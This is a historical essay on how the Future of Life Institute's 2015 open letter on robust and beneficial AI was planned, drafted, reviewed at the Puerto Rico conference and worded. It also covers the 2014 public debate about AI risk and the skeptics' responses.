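# How the 2015 Open Letter on Robust and Beneficial AI Was Drafted and Worded

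## What was the letter, and why was AI risk hard for researchers to discuss in 2014?

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* is a four-paragraph open letter on the aims of artificial intelligence (AI) research. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit less than a year old, released it in January 2015. The letter's signers recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They attached a longer document with examples of such research. They did not ask for a law or a pause. More than eight thousand people eventually signed, including the founders of DeepMind, the two researchers who wrote the standard AI textbook, and the president of the field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

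In 2014, many scientists had to be persuaded to endorse research on AI risk, although scientists usually endorse more research readily. They were reluctant largely because the people warning about the risk came from outside AI and newspapers had amplified the warnings.

### The institute and its first goal

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the spring of 2014 with his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) gives the fullest account of their aims. In it, Tegmark recalls that Chita-Tegmark insisted on a positive name, as far as possible from "Doom & Gloom Institute", and that Tallinn agreed to put in up to $100,000 a year. About thirty students, professors and other thinkers from the Boston area came to the first meeting,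 at the Tegmarks' house on 15 March 2014. They thought biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change all deserved attention, but agreed that the first major goal should be to help make AI-safety research mainstream.

AI-safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing harm that their builders never intended. A few people already did this work, but FLI wanted mainstream AI researchers, the ones who publish at the big conferences and run the laboratories, to treat it as part of their job. FLI's founders were badly placed to make that case because none was an established AI researcher. Tegmark himself describes the group as outsiders whom the field's leaders did not know.

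### A worry from outside the field

Tegmark defines superintelligence as general intelligence far beyond the human level. In practice, people use the word for AI that would outdo humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a disaster from which humanity's prospects could never recover. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced that concept in 2002, according to *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of him (Khatchadourian, 2015).

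The argument that joins the two terms dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A machine better than people at every such task could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". A superintelligent system would by definition be very good at reaching its goals, so it could be dangerous without any malice if those goals left out something people need.

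Bostrom also argued that because extinction would eliminate everything that might have come afterwards, even a tiny cut in its probability has enormous value. In one example reported by Khatchadourian, if there is a one per cent chance of a future with trillions of digital minds, then lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion present-day lives. This arithmetic was unlikely to persuade engineers whose robots still struggled to open doors. Tegmark makes a much more modest argument, that people buy home insurance without expecting a fire, and they need only think the risk from AI is non-negligible to support a modest amount of safety research.

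Khatchadourian gives a historical explanation for why the subject belonged to philosophers and physicists. The founders of AI in the 1950s hoped to build a mind. Their programs worked in the laboratory but failed in everyday situations, enthusiasm collapsed, and researchers broke the problem into pieces such as vision and speech. Each piece was so hard that the consequences of complete success came to seem distant, even silly. Other people took up the question of what success would mean. Many were transhumanists, who expected technology to transform the human condition and debated the prospect in online discussion groups. Bostrom came from that community. Tegmark similarly says that in the decade before 2014, a handful of independent thinkers did most of the work and had little effect on the field, while many AI researchers who shared the concern kept quiet for fear of looking like alarmists.

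### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

AI researchers had examined the matter once on their own initiative. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the AAAI, commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The AAAI charged the panel with addressing "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures", explicitly including machines that might match or surpass human intelligence. Horvitz, who had known Good personally, told Khatchadourian that even someone who found the scenarios crazy or improbable could usefully ask whether researchers might do something in advance about a bad outcome.

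AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists twenty-five prominent AI researchers as members. They included Tom Dietterich, who was AAAI president when the letter came out, and Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later criticized alarm about AI. The members conferred by email and phone for some months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. One group covered long-term fears, another shorter-term problems, and a third legal and ethical questions.

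Horvitz and Selman summarized the panel's results in an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Overall, the members were skeptical of an intelligence explosion, a coming "singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The long-term group suggested that scientists explain to the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. But the members also saw value in more research on understanding and verifying how complex computational systems behave, to minimize unexpected outcomes, and some wanted technical work on what "intelligence explosion" might mean. For the nearer term, they asked for research on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning, and on how criminals or hostile governments might use AI for their own ends. The legal and ethical group considered who should pay when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake.

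Horvitz and Selman were careful to limit their comparison with 1975. The biologists had faced a fast-moving technique and a recent moratorium on experiments, while AI researchers openly described their field's progress as somewhat disappointing.

The panel members' views varied more than its summary showed. David McAllester, who led the long-term group, told Khatchadourian that he was uncomfortable claiming ninety-nine per cent certainty of safety for fifty years, because it felt like hubris. But Selman remembered the prevailing mood as "This is interesting, but it's all academic—it's not going to happen." In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides looking back on the panel five years later, he added that the warnings had come from outside AI and that members had found them too alarmist.

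The panel's skepticism made it a more useful precedent for anyone who wanted AI researchers to endorse safety work. Leading members of the profession had judged a loss of control unlikely but still thought research on predictable, verifiable systems worthwhile. A researcher could agree with them without conceding anything to Bostrom. That is probably why the Future of Life Institute cited the panel in the letter, though the citation is selective. The letter presents the study as an outgrowth of interest in AI's benefits to society and mentions neither the anxieties that the AAAI had asked its members to assess nor their skepticism. By then, the panel had also led to a respectable and much longer project. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced that project's roots to the 2008–09 discussions.

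### The headlines of 2014

Although researchers found AI risk hard to discuss in 2014, it was getting public attention. An op-ed on AI by Tegmark, Stephen Hawking and two co-authors drew press coverage, and Bostrom then published *Superintelligence*, a dense book that became a bestseller. He argued that a machine able to improve itself might pose a greater danger than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons, and compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb. On 2 August Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

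Musk went further on 24 October, at a symposium for the centennial of MIT's aeronautics department. Most of the audience's questions were about space travel, according to a Mashable report quoted in *Elon Musk interviewed at MIT AeroAstro Centennial event* (Payne, 2014). One person asked about AI. Musk guessed that it was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, urged governments to start regulating it, and said, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." He then described the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon, but it doesn't work out. The coverage included HotHardware's *Could It Be SATAN?!* and International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola*.

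Tegmark, who met Musk at the event, complained that most media reported only Musk's remark about the demon, and generally out of context. Reporters did exaggerate the place of AI in the talk, since a few sentences got more attention than an hour on space exploration. But they did not have to exaggerate Musk's view of AI. His full answer is no milder than the excerpt, and two months earlier he had compared AI with nuclear weapons without being asked.

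Hawking's best-known warning also began as an answer to a question about something else. In December the BBC asked him about his new speech system, which involved a basic form of AI. He said that the primitive kinds developed so far had proved very useful, but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". His reasoning was the same as Good's: such a machine would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and humans, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time", but the headline mentioned only Hawking.

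Tegmark says he lost count of the articles illustrated with an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. He finds as many as three mistakes in the typical one: that AI is dangerous only if machines become conscious, turn evil, or have robot bodies. Good's argument doesn't depend on any of these. But a researcher who knew about the concern only from newspapers could reasonably conclude that it was based on the plot of a film. Khatchadourian thought that both sides of the debate were caricatured because they were arguing in blogs and the popular press, without peer review.

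### The researchers who disagreed

Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor who had helped create the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter industrial robot, made the skeptics' case at length that November. His essay, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), which the site Robohub reprinted, opens by telling readers to relax. He thought the fear came from mistaking one real advance for a much larger one. Deep learning, the technique behind the recent successes, had enabled machines to sort inputs into classes. A program could label a picture as a cat, but it did not know what a cat was, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, and it had no goals of its own.

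Brooks did not expect faster chips to supply what AI was missing. He observed that people had flown winged machines for over a century, but engineers had only very recently landed one on a branch as a bird does. They did it mainly by working out the mathematics of stalling, with some help from computing power. His Roomba, perhaps the most purposeful robot then in use, had no awareness that humans exist. A machine that could outwit people would need far harder inventions, which Brooks expected to take centuries. When Tegmark asked by email whether he was 100% sure, and not just 99%, that human-level AI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime, Brooks maintained that he was 100% sure.

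Brooks's essay argues well that the systems of 2014 understood very little, but it is weaker on dates. He cites an analysis of 95 past predictions of human-level AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, and concludes that no one knows when it will come. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with his own confidence in forecasting over centuries. He also argues throughout against the fear of malevolent machines, whereas Bostrom and Tegmark feared competent machines with the wrong goals.

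Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the skeptics their most famous line after the letter had appeared. Siegel (2015) posted the interview, *The case against killer robots*, on 27 February 2015. Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought human-level AI would require significantly different algorithms. Translation programs had already processed more text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated far worse than people did. He worried more about jobs. In Splinter's copy of the interview he also says of evil AI, "I don't know how to productively work on that", so he doubted that the work would be useful as well as thinking it was too early. Workable projects could answer the first objection even if he still expected advanced AI to be far off.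 Tegmark, who knew him, wrote that Ng did care about AI safety but put short-term problems first because he expected a long wait. Ng also told him that worry about AI risk could be a harmful distraction and slow the field down.

Others felt that the warnings maligned their profession. Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex" and thought that one-sided attention to the risks was impugning the field. Understandably, people who had spent their careers on problems such as speech recognition resented being told that their work was dangerous by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who were not AI researchers.

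Meanwhile, opinion inside AI was shifting for reasons that had little to do with either man. Selman described a change of sentiment since 2009 among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. After more than fifty years, systems were starting to see and hear. Companies were also investing more in the field than ever before. More researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, but they had reached no consensus about what to do. Techniques like face recognition were already in use and would be much harder to restrict than the dangerous experiments that the biologists of 1975 could contain behind physical barriers. Selman thought it more promising for researchers to agree on building safeguards into AI systems, such as provable constraints on their behavior, and he saw many interesting research opportunities in doing so.

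## How was the letter drafted around the Puerto Rico conference, and who had a say?

Selman was on the eleven-person organizing committee of a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers reached roughly that kind of agreement. FLI's organizers had written the longer of two texts, a list of research priorities, beforehand. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark drafted it in 2014, and participants commented on it. The organizers also passed around the open letter, and almost everyone signed it. The letter closely follows the introduction to the priorities document, so most of its wording probably came from the same three people. But nobody involved appears to have said in print who wrote the letter, and no drafts of either text have surfaced.

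### Planning and drafting in 2014

Tegmark and Russell first worked together on the op-ed that drew press attention in 2014. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate and Tegmark's colleague at MIT, had suggested it as FLI's first step. Tegmark had never met Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, but approached him, and Russell agreed to co-author the piece with him and Wilczek. It went through many edits, but *The New York Times* and many other American newspapers turned it down, and it ended up on Tegmark's Huffington Post blog.

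The two men met in a Paris café in June 2014. Russell said progress in AI had persuaded him that human-level AI was a real possibility this century. He was hopeful, but he thought a good outcome depended on answering some very hard questions, and he wanted researchers to start early enough to have the answers in time. The long-term part of the priorities document opens with a more cautious version of this argument.

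FLI must have been planning its conference by about then, since the preparations took at least six months, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Tegmark expected eminent researchers to be reluctant to attend. He considers the alliance with Russell FLI's most important response to this, because it let the institute bring leaders of the field onto the organizing committee.

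The conference's web page, the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), lists eleven committee members. Nine worked in AI: Russell; his textbook co-author Peter Norvig of Google; Horvitz and Selman from the AAAI panel; Francesca Rossi, then president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence; Murray Shanahan of Imperial College; and the three founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. The other two were Tegmark and Erik Brynjolfsson, who studies the digital economy at MIT. Seven local organizers, mostly from FLI, formed a separate group, and only Tegmark belonged to both.

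Some of these people already had ties to FLI. Hassabis had visited Tegmark at MIT about two years before Tegmark toured DeepMind's London offices in January 2014. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder of the Puerto Rico conference, introduced himself to Hassabis at an AI conference in 2011 and soon invested in DeepMind, according to Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds* (2015). So a third of the committee's AI members had founded a company that Tallinn had backed. DeepMind's support was valuable to FLI, but it is weak evidence that the institute had won over people with no previous interest in the subject.

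FLI spent the rest of 2014 collecting ideas for safety research from around the world and asking for comments on a growing list of projects. Tegmark says that Russell and a group of young volunteers, especially Dewey, János Krámar and Richard Mallah, helped FLI distil the list into a document for discussion at the conference. According to a footnote in FLI's version of 23 January 2015, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted the initial version "with major input" from Krámar and Mallah.

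The conference's booklet of biographies, the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *The Future of AI* (2015), profiles the three volunteers. Dewey had worked at Google and held a fellowship on machine superintelligence at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford. Krámar had spent part of 2010 as a visiting fellow at the forerunner of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make superintelligent machines safe. Mallah ran AI research at a software company, Cambridge Semantics, and was a member of FLI. All five main contributors therefore either belonged to FLI or already took the long-term risk seriously. Skeptics and specialists in nearer-term problems gave their views later, as reviewers.

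Dewey may have done a large share of the writing. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) recorded an unnamed staff member, almost certainly Dewey, as "Organizer / technical agenda author" for the conference. The Oxford Martin School, which housed his programme, lists the Future of Life Institute's document under his name alone. However, institutions keep such pages to show their own staff's work, so the omission of co-authors is little evidence that he wrote it alone.

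The drafters were at work by 27 November 2014, when one of them consulted a website listed in the priorities document's bibliography. The bibliography also lists at least six technical reports from MIRI, on topics such as how a machine could learn human values. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), its director, Nate Soares, says the institute wrote a series of overview papers to prepare for the Puerto Rico conference, and he notes with satisfaction that the priorities document cites MIRI's work extensively. MIRI's staff thus influenced the long-term half of the document, though none of them is named as a drafter.

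Elon Musk also saw some of the documents before the meeting. On 27 December, after a phone call in which Tegmark answered Musk's doubts about the whole plan, Musk emailed that the "docs look fine". Tegmark does not identify the documents, which may have been plans for a grants programme, the research priorities, or both.

### The arrangements in San Juan

The organizers tried to make the invitation hard to refuse. They called the conference "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", which Tegmark describes as "the most non-alarmist title we could come up with". They held it at a beach resort in Puerto Rico in January, and Tallinn's funding made attendance free. Tegmark also phoned many AI researchers himself to get enough well-known participants to attract the others.

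The organizers did not admit journalists. Tegmark lists the ban, along with the beach, among the inducements for reluctant researchers. He also attributes it to the coverage of Musk's talk at MIT, which convinced him that reporters would look for divisions while FLI was looking for common ground. According to the conference page, the organizers wanted candid and constructive discussion. These reasons are compatible, and any of them would have appealed to a researcher who feared looking like an alarmist.

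FLI also imposed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear at a meeting but may not reveal who said it. The conference page also has a stricter promise that nobody's talks or statements would be shared without permission. Many speakers gave permission and their slides are public, but the discussions are not. If anyone in San Juan objected to a phrase in the letter, the rule barred other participants from revealing who it was.

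Participants arrived on the evening of Friday 2 January and left after lunch on Monday 5 January. Saturday morning began with four overview talks. The legal scholar Ryan Calo spoke on law, Brynjolfsson on economics, Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta on creating human-level AI, and Russell on the long-term future. The organizers then held a session of about three hours on each of four subjects, usually with a few twenty-minute talks followed by a panel.

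Economics came first, on Saturday afternoon. The speakers considered how to reap "the economic bounty from AI" while limiting harm to the labour market. On Sunday morning Hassabis, Dileep George of the AI company Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon discussed how and when human-level AI might arrive. The organizers asked participants to save questions about the consequences, including whether machines would have goals, for that day's 4 p.m. session. The last session, on Monday morning, covered law and ethics, from liability for self-driving cars to military systems. Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, was on the panel.

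Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke at the Sunday afternoon session, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The panel that followed included Legg, Shanahan, the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had coined the term "singularity", and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who had worked on the dangers of superintelligence for years. The participants used stronger language than the letter does. According to Wired, Tallinn recalled in his talk watching a DeepMind program master the arcade game Breakout. He had marvelled at it as a technologist, but it had also struck him as "a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin".

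The organizers named the most contentious subject openly in the programme but gave it only a quarter of the main sessions. Attendees interested in economics or law could spend most of the conference on problems that nobody considered science fiction. The priorities document has a similar structure, starting with economics, followed by law and ethics, near-term computer science, and finally the long term. The same people evidently prepared the agenda and the document for the meeting to discuss, since both contain the same joke. In the programme's version, if self-driving cars halved America's 32,000 annual road deaths, car makers would get 16,000 lawsuits instead of thank-you notes. The document's version has 40,000 deaths and 20,000 lawsuits.

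### Who was there

Popular Science counted roughly 70 researchers and reported that the organizers would not release a full list. Conn (2015) gives about 80 in *2015*, FLI's review of its year. The higher figure looks right, because the caption FLI later published under the group photograph lists 79 people.

They disagreed about a lot. Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, gave what Tegmark calls a passionate defence of the view that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Yudkowsky was also there. Selman thought it was reasonable for a few people to study superintelligence, but told Popular Science that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us".

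In early 2015 Tegmark wrote in an essay for Edge that most of the AI researchers at the conference put the odds of human-level machines within our lifetimes above 50 per cent. He does not say how he established this or how many people answered. Even if the figure is accurate, it describes people who had accepted an invitation to discuss the subject. The photograph does not show the skeptics Brooks, Ng and Etzioni, or the best-known researchers in deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Etzioni, Hinton, LeCun and Bengio all later signed the letter.

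This makes the agreement in San Juan less remarkable than Tegmark found it, though it surprised at least one participant with long experience of the argument. Soares arrived expecting objections to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk. In MIRI's review of the year, he wrote that he instead met "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead", and people who wanted to work on them together. The same post announces a MIRI fundraiser, so he had a reason to describe the turning point vividly. Selman's comments also show that the agreement was limited, since participants could agree that there was research to do while holding very different opinions about the chance of disaster.

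### What the participants changed

According to Tegmark, the organizers improved and finalized the priorities document "based on further input from the conference participants", but he gives no example of a change. The footnote in the January version thanks seventeen people by name, "and many others", for feedback. Six of the seventeen were on the organizing committee. In all, eight of the committee's eleven members are credited as drafters or reviewers, all except Legg, Norvig and Suleyman.

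Some of the feedback probably came from outside the conference. Horvitz and the MIT computer scientist Leslie Kaelbling are among the seventeen, but neither appears in the photograph or in the booklet of biographies. They may still have attended, because the booklet also omits a few people who are in the photograph. But FLI had been asking for comments since the previous year, and the footnote does not separate comments that arrived before the meeting from those made there.

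The document refers to the reviewers' own work in several places. The discussion of jobs cites Michael Osborne's estimates of which occupations computers could take over, and books and reports by Brynjolfsson and James Manyika of McKinsey. The legal passage mentions Calo's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission. The questions about autonomous weapons draw on papers by Heather Roff, who spoke on that subject on the Monday. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed these questions in *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015) and noted that Roff belonged to one of the campaign's founding organizations. Some of these passages may have come from comments in San Juan, but the drafters could just as well have read the papers in 2014 and invited the people who wrote them.

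The programme contains no session for going through either text, but it sets aside more than two hours after lunch on both Saturday and Sunday for "free play/breakout sessions on the beach", followed by fifteen minutes of reports. Small groups may have worked on the priorities then, or participants may have given the drafters their comments over dinner. At FLI's next large conference, at Asilomar in 2017, small groups rewrote a list of proposed principles, and the organizers surveyed everyone on each version and kept only principles that at least 90 per cent supported. Tegmark describes that procedure in detail but reports no vote or survey on the wording in Puerto Rico, which suggests that participants in 2015 were commenting on a text that other people controlled.

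The document was not quite final when they left. The Future of Life Institute's January version is marked "Last updated January 23, 2015", twelve days after the letter's release. The update was probably small, because the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had already described a twelve-page document in an article from about 18 January, and the passages it quoted on robustness and human control match the later version, including the page numbers.

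The drafters made larger changes during the year, before *AI Magazine*, the AAAI's magazine, published the Future of Life Institute's document as an article by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark in its winter 2015 issue. They added a question about whether autonomous weapons would become "the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists". They extended the story of Ernest Rutherford dismissing nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933 by adding that Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. They also wrote a new conclusion, in which they complained that people had called the agenda "anti-AI", a description they vigorously contested. These additions made the document a little blunter than the January version, which most of the leading researchers had endorsed.

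The letter, by contrast, stayed the same. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Tallinn had co-founded at Cambridge, reproduced the full text in a notice titled *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) on 11 January, the day the letter was released. That text matches the one on the Future of Life Institute's page, which FLI continued to display after thousands more people had signed.

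### Where the letter came from

Several accounts describe experts meeting at the conference, discovering that they agreed, and writing down what they agreed on. In the first chapter of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark writes that a remarkable consensus emerged there, "which we codified in an open letter". Soares says that the consensus "resulted in" the letter and the priorities document. CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, reported that the conference "resulted in" the priorities document, and Conn calls that document the conference's key product.

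Other accounts from the time give the Future of Life Institute (FLI) a larger part. The news story *Elon Musk and scientists agree* describes a letter "drafted by the Future of Life Institute". FLI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) calls it "FLI-organized", which could mean that the institute wrote the letter or only that it collected the signatures. The *AI Magazine* version of FLI's priorities document gives a third account, describing the document itself as "the basis for an open letter".

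According to Tegmark's epilogue to the book, the priorities document existed before anyone reached Puerto Rico. The conference could only have improved it, which rules out the simplest version of the first account. Tegmark says the organizers "passed around" the text of the letter at the meeting, and Wired reported that delegates signed it there. An attendee's entry in the records of the Future of Humanity Institute also describes the letter as "circulated at the conference", and Conn adds that essentially everyone had signed by the end. The Future of Life Institute's *January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) says that "we produced two open letters" after Puerto Rico, but this must be loose phrasing, at least for the first letter, because a version that people could sign existed by 5 January.

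A comparison of the letter with the document's introduction supports the account in *AI Magazine*. Most of the letter's first three paragraphs appear in the introduction almost word for word, in the same order. The main differences are small:

| Letter, 11 January 2015 | Priorities document, 23 January 2015 |
|---|---|
| "probabilistic and decision-theoretic representations" | "probabilistic representations" |
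| "it is important to research how to reap its benefits" | "it is valuable to investigate how to reap its benefits" |
| "We recommend expanded research" | "The present document can be viewed as a natural continuation" |
| "increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial" | "robust in the sense that the benefits are guaranteed" |

Whoever prepared the letter only had to add a recommendation, a reference to the attachment and a closing sentence. The first difference looks like a specialist's correction, since decision theory had been central to both Russell's and Horvitz's work, but nobody has said they made it. The second difference makes the letter slightly firmer than the document.

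This comparison doesn't rule out that the drafters copied sentences from the letter into the introduction, because the earliest dated version of the document is later than the letter. The statement in *AI Magazine* makes that unlikely, and two of the three people who published it, Russell and Tegmark, were on the committee that organized the conference. Most likely, the drafters wrote an introduction to the priorities in late 2014, and one or more of the organizers turned it into a letter shortly before or during the conference. If so, "codified" is a fair word for what the signatures did, because the participants confirmed a position that the organizers had spent months preparing with help from some of those participants.

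Only Popular Science names a contributor to the letter itself, saying that Selman "contributed to FLI's open letter and research document". The reporter had interviewed him, so this may be accurate, or it may loosely describe the feedback for which the research document thanks him. If Selman did help with the letter, its wording was influenced by someone who thought the popular fear of superintelligence was exaggerated. He told the magazine that the letter's purpose was to calm the hysteria in the press and draw attention to nearer problems. Tegmark wanted mainstream researchers to work on superintelligence as well, so the two men could support the same four paragraphs for different reasons.

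### The ten authors in *AI Magazine*

Scholarly indexes list different authors for the letter. *AI Magazine* reprinted the Future of Life Institute's letter on 31 December 2015 as a letter to the editor, with ten authors: Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz, Selman, Rossi, Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, George and Scott Phoenix, who had founded Vicarious with George. All ten came from AI, and the list does not include Tegmark or Dewey.

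This list is poor evidence of who drafted the text. The same ten names, in the same order, head the Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories. The magazine, or whoever submitted the letter, seems to have listed the first ten signers as the authors. The magazine's online copy also still has the placeholder "see page X" where the reference to the priorities document should be, so nobody prepared the entry with great care.

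Tegmark signed the letter, according to CSER, and FLI's page lists him as the contact for questions, but he is not among the prominent signatories there. Musk comes thirty-seventh, after Tallinn and thirty-five people from AI. In keeping with FLI's first goal, the organizers listed people from AI first and left out most of their own names. The magazine's author list added to this effect, perhaps by accident.

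### What only the drafts could settle

More than 70 people had signed the letter by its release on 11 January, when FLI posted its announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015). Hawking had signed but is not in the conference photograph, so the organizers were evidently collecting signatures elsewhere by then. It is unknown whether they also changed the wording in the six days after the meeting. It is also unknown who the few participants who did not sign in San Juan were, and whether they objected to the text, objected to open letters in general, or had no objection.

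The larger gap in the published record is why the letter is so mild, when several people who helped prepare the conference held views that were far from mild. A cautious reviewer may have had mentions of superintelligence or extinction removed from an early draft, though no published source reports this. The drafters may equally well have left such words out from the start, after a year of watching what newspapers did with them. Tegmark's remark that he chose the least alarmist title he could find is direct evidence of deliberate mildness, but it concerns the name of the conference. It is reasonable to infer that the letter was also deliberately mild, since the same people circulated it at the same meeting.

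## What does the letter say, and what did a signer agree to?

A signer agreed that AI was advancing, that researchers should do more to make it reliable and good for society, and that some of this work could begin at once. Someone could accept all of that whether they thought AI might end human history or only cause a few car crashes. Two phrases in the third paragraph commit a signer to more than they seem to. One describes most AI techniques as "neutral with respect to purpose", and the other says AI systems "must do what we want them to do".

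### Successes, investment and pitfalls

The Future of Life Institute's letter opens with a short history of AI research. The drafters wrote that researchers had concentrated for about twenty years on intelligent agents, meaning systems that perceive an environment and act in it. They defined intelligence as "the ability to make good decisions, plans, or inferences". They credited recent progress to probabilistic methods and statistical learning, exchange with fields such as control theory and neuroscience, and more data and processing power. Their examples of success include speech recognition, machine translation and legged locomotion.

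Hardly anyone in AI would have disputed this in 2015. Researchers could take the definition of intelligence as a plain description of their work. The definition also suited people who feared superintelligence, because I. J. Good's argument requires a machine that makes very good decisions, not one that is conscious or malicious. The drafters wrote of successes in "component tasks", so nobody had to agree that these would add up to a general intelligence. Two of the earliest signers, Dietterich and Horvitz, thought they had not done so. In *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), they described slow but steady progress on "wedges" of intelligence and surprisingly little on general intelligence.

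The letter's second paragraph describes a "virtuous cycle" of investment. Once a technique leaves the laboratory and becomes commercially valuable, even a small improvement is worth a lot of money, which attracts investment and leads to more improvement. A worried reader could agree that this cycle exists but doubt that it is virtuous, since a process that pays for itself is hard to stop.

They then reported a "broad consensus" that AI research was "progressing steadily" and that its impact on society was likely to increase. They cited no survey, but these two claims hardly needed one, since even Rodney Brooks thought deep learning was a real advance. "Steadily" doesn't specify how fast the research was progressing. In the institute's announcement of the same day, which did not require signatures, Galef wrote of "rapid progress" instead. The University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate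 research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) misquotes "likely to increase" as "liable to increase", which makes the impact sound unwelcome.

The drafters were much bolder about the benefits. They called them "huge", reasoning that everything civilization offers is a product of human intelligence, and described the eradication of disease and poverty as "not unfathomable". Because of the double negative, signers did not have to predict that it would happen. Nick Bostrom, who signed, could agree with the reasoning, because his fears also rest on how much intelligence can do. But the drafters wrote of AI as "tools" that magnify human intelligence, and Brooks had used the word "tool" in the title of his essay against alarm about AI. People who expected machines to act for themselves therefore had to concede more than the skeptics did to accept this wording.

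The paragraph ends with the letter's only explicit reference to harm, the phrase "potential pitfalls". The letter gives AI's "great potential", not the size of any danger, as the reason to study how to avoid them. People worried about extinction and people worried about faulty software could both agree with this, since either problem would keep people from getting AI's benefits.

### Why the research was "timely"

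In the third paragraph, the drafters wrote that progress had made it "timely" to study how to maximize AI's benefit to society. "Timely" is weaker than "urgent", and readers could accept it for different reasons. An engineer might want methods for checking self-driving cars soon, because several companies were already working on them. Stuart Russell wanted an early start on a distant problem because he thought it was very hard. The drafters also wrote that research should focus "not only on making AI more capable" but also on its benefit to society, so no one had to give up research on capability.

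The letter calls for research on "maximizing the societal benefit" of AI, but nobody had measured that benefit, and the drafters did not explain how to add up benefits to different people or weigh a likely gain against a small chance of disaster. An economist could read the phrase as a call to share the proceeds of automation. Bostrom would put humanity's survival first because of the weight he gives future generations. Someone who wanted to speed up AI could also appeal to the phrase, since people die when a cure is delayed.

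The drafters wrote that the field of AI had "focused largely" on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose", and they described studies of AI's impact, such as the AAAI panel, as an expansion of that field. A route-planning algorithm, for example, will find the fastest road for an ambulance or a getaway car. Researchers had improved such algorithms and left the destination to the user. This is a fair account of the history, and "largely" allows for exceptions. But the drafters made a real concession by placing the new studies within "the field of AI itself", which implies that AI researchers cannot leave questions of purpose entirely to philosophers and lawyers, as the profession mostly had.

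Russell later developed the point into a much stronger argument in a publication of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. Under what he calls the standard model, people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. He expects this model to become untenable in real applications because people cannot specify objectives completely and correctly. A purpose-neutral technique is then itself a hazard, since it pursues a mistaken objective as competently as a correct one. He proposes machines that are uncertain about the true objective and therefore defer to people. The 2015 signers had agreed only to a sentence from which this argument can start.

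### "Robust and beneficial"

The signers then recommended, in a single sentence, "expanded research" to ensure that "increasingly capable" systems are robust and beneficial. "Expanded" implies that some research already existed, but the letter does not specify how much more the signers wanted. "Increasingly capable" has no upper limit, so it covers a better spam filter and, for anyone who expects one, a superintelligence.

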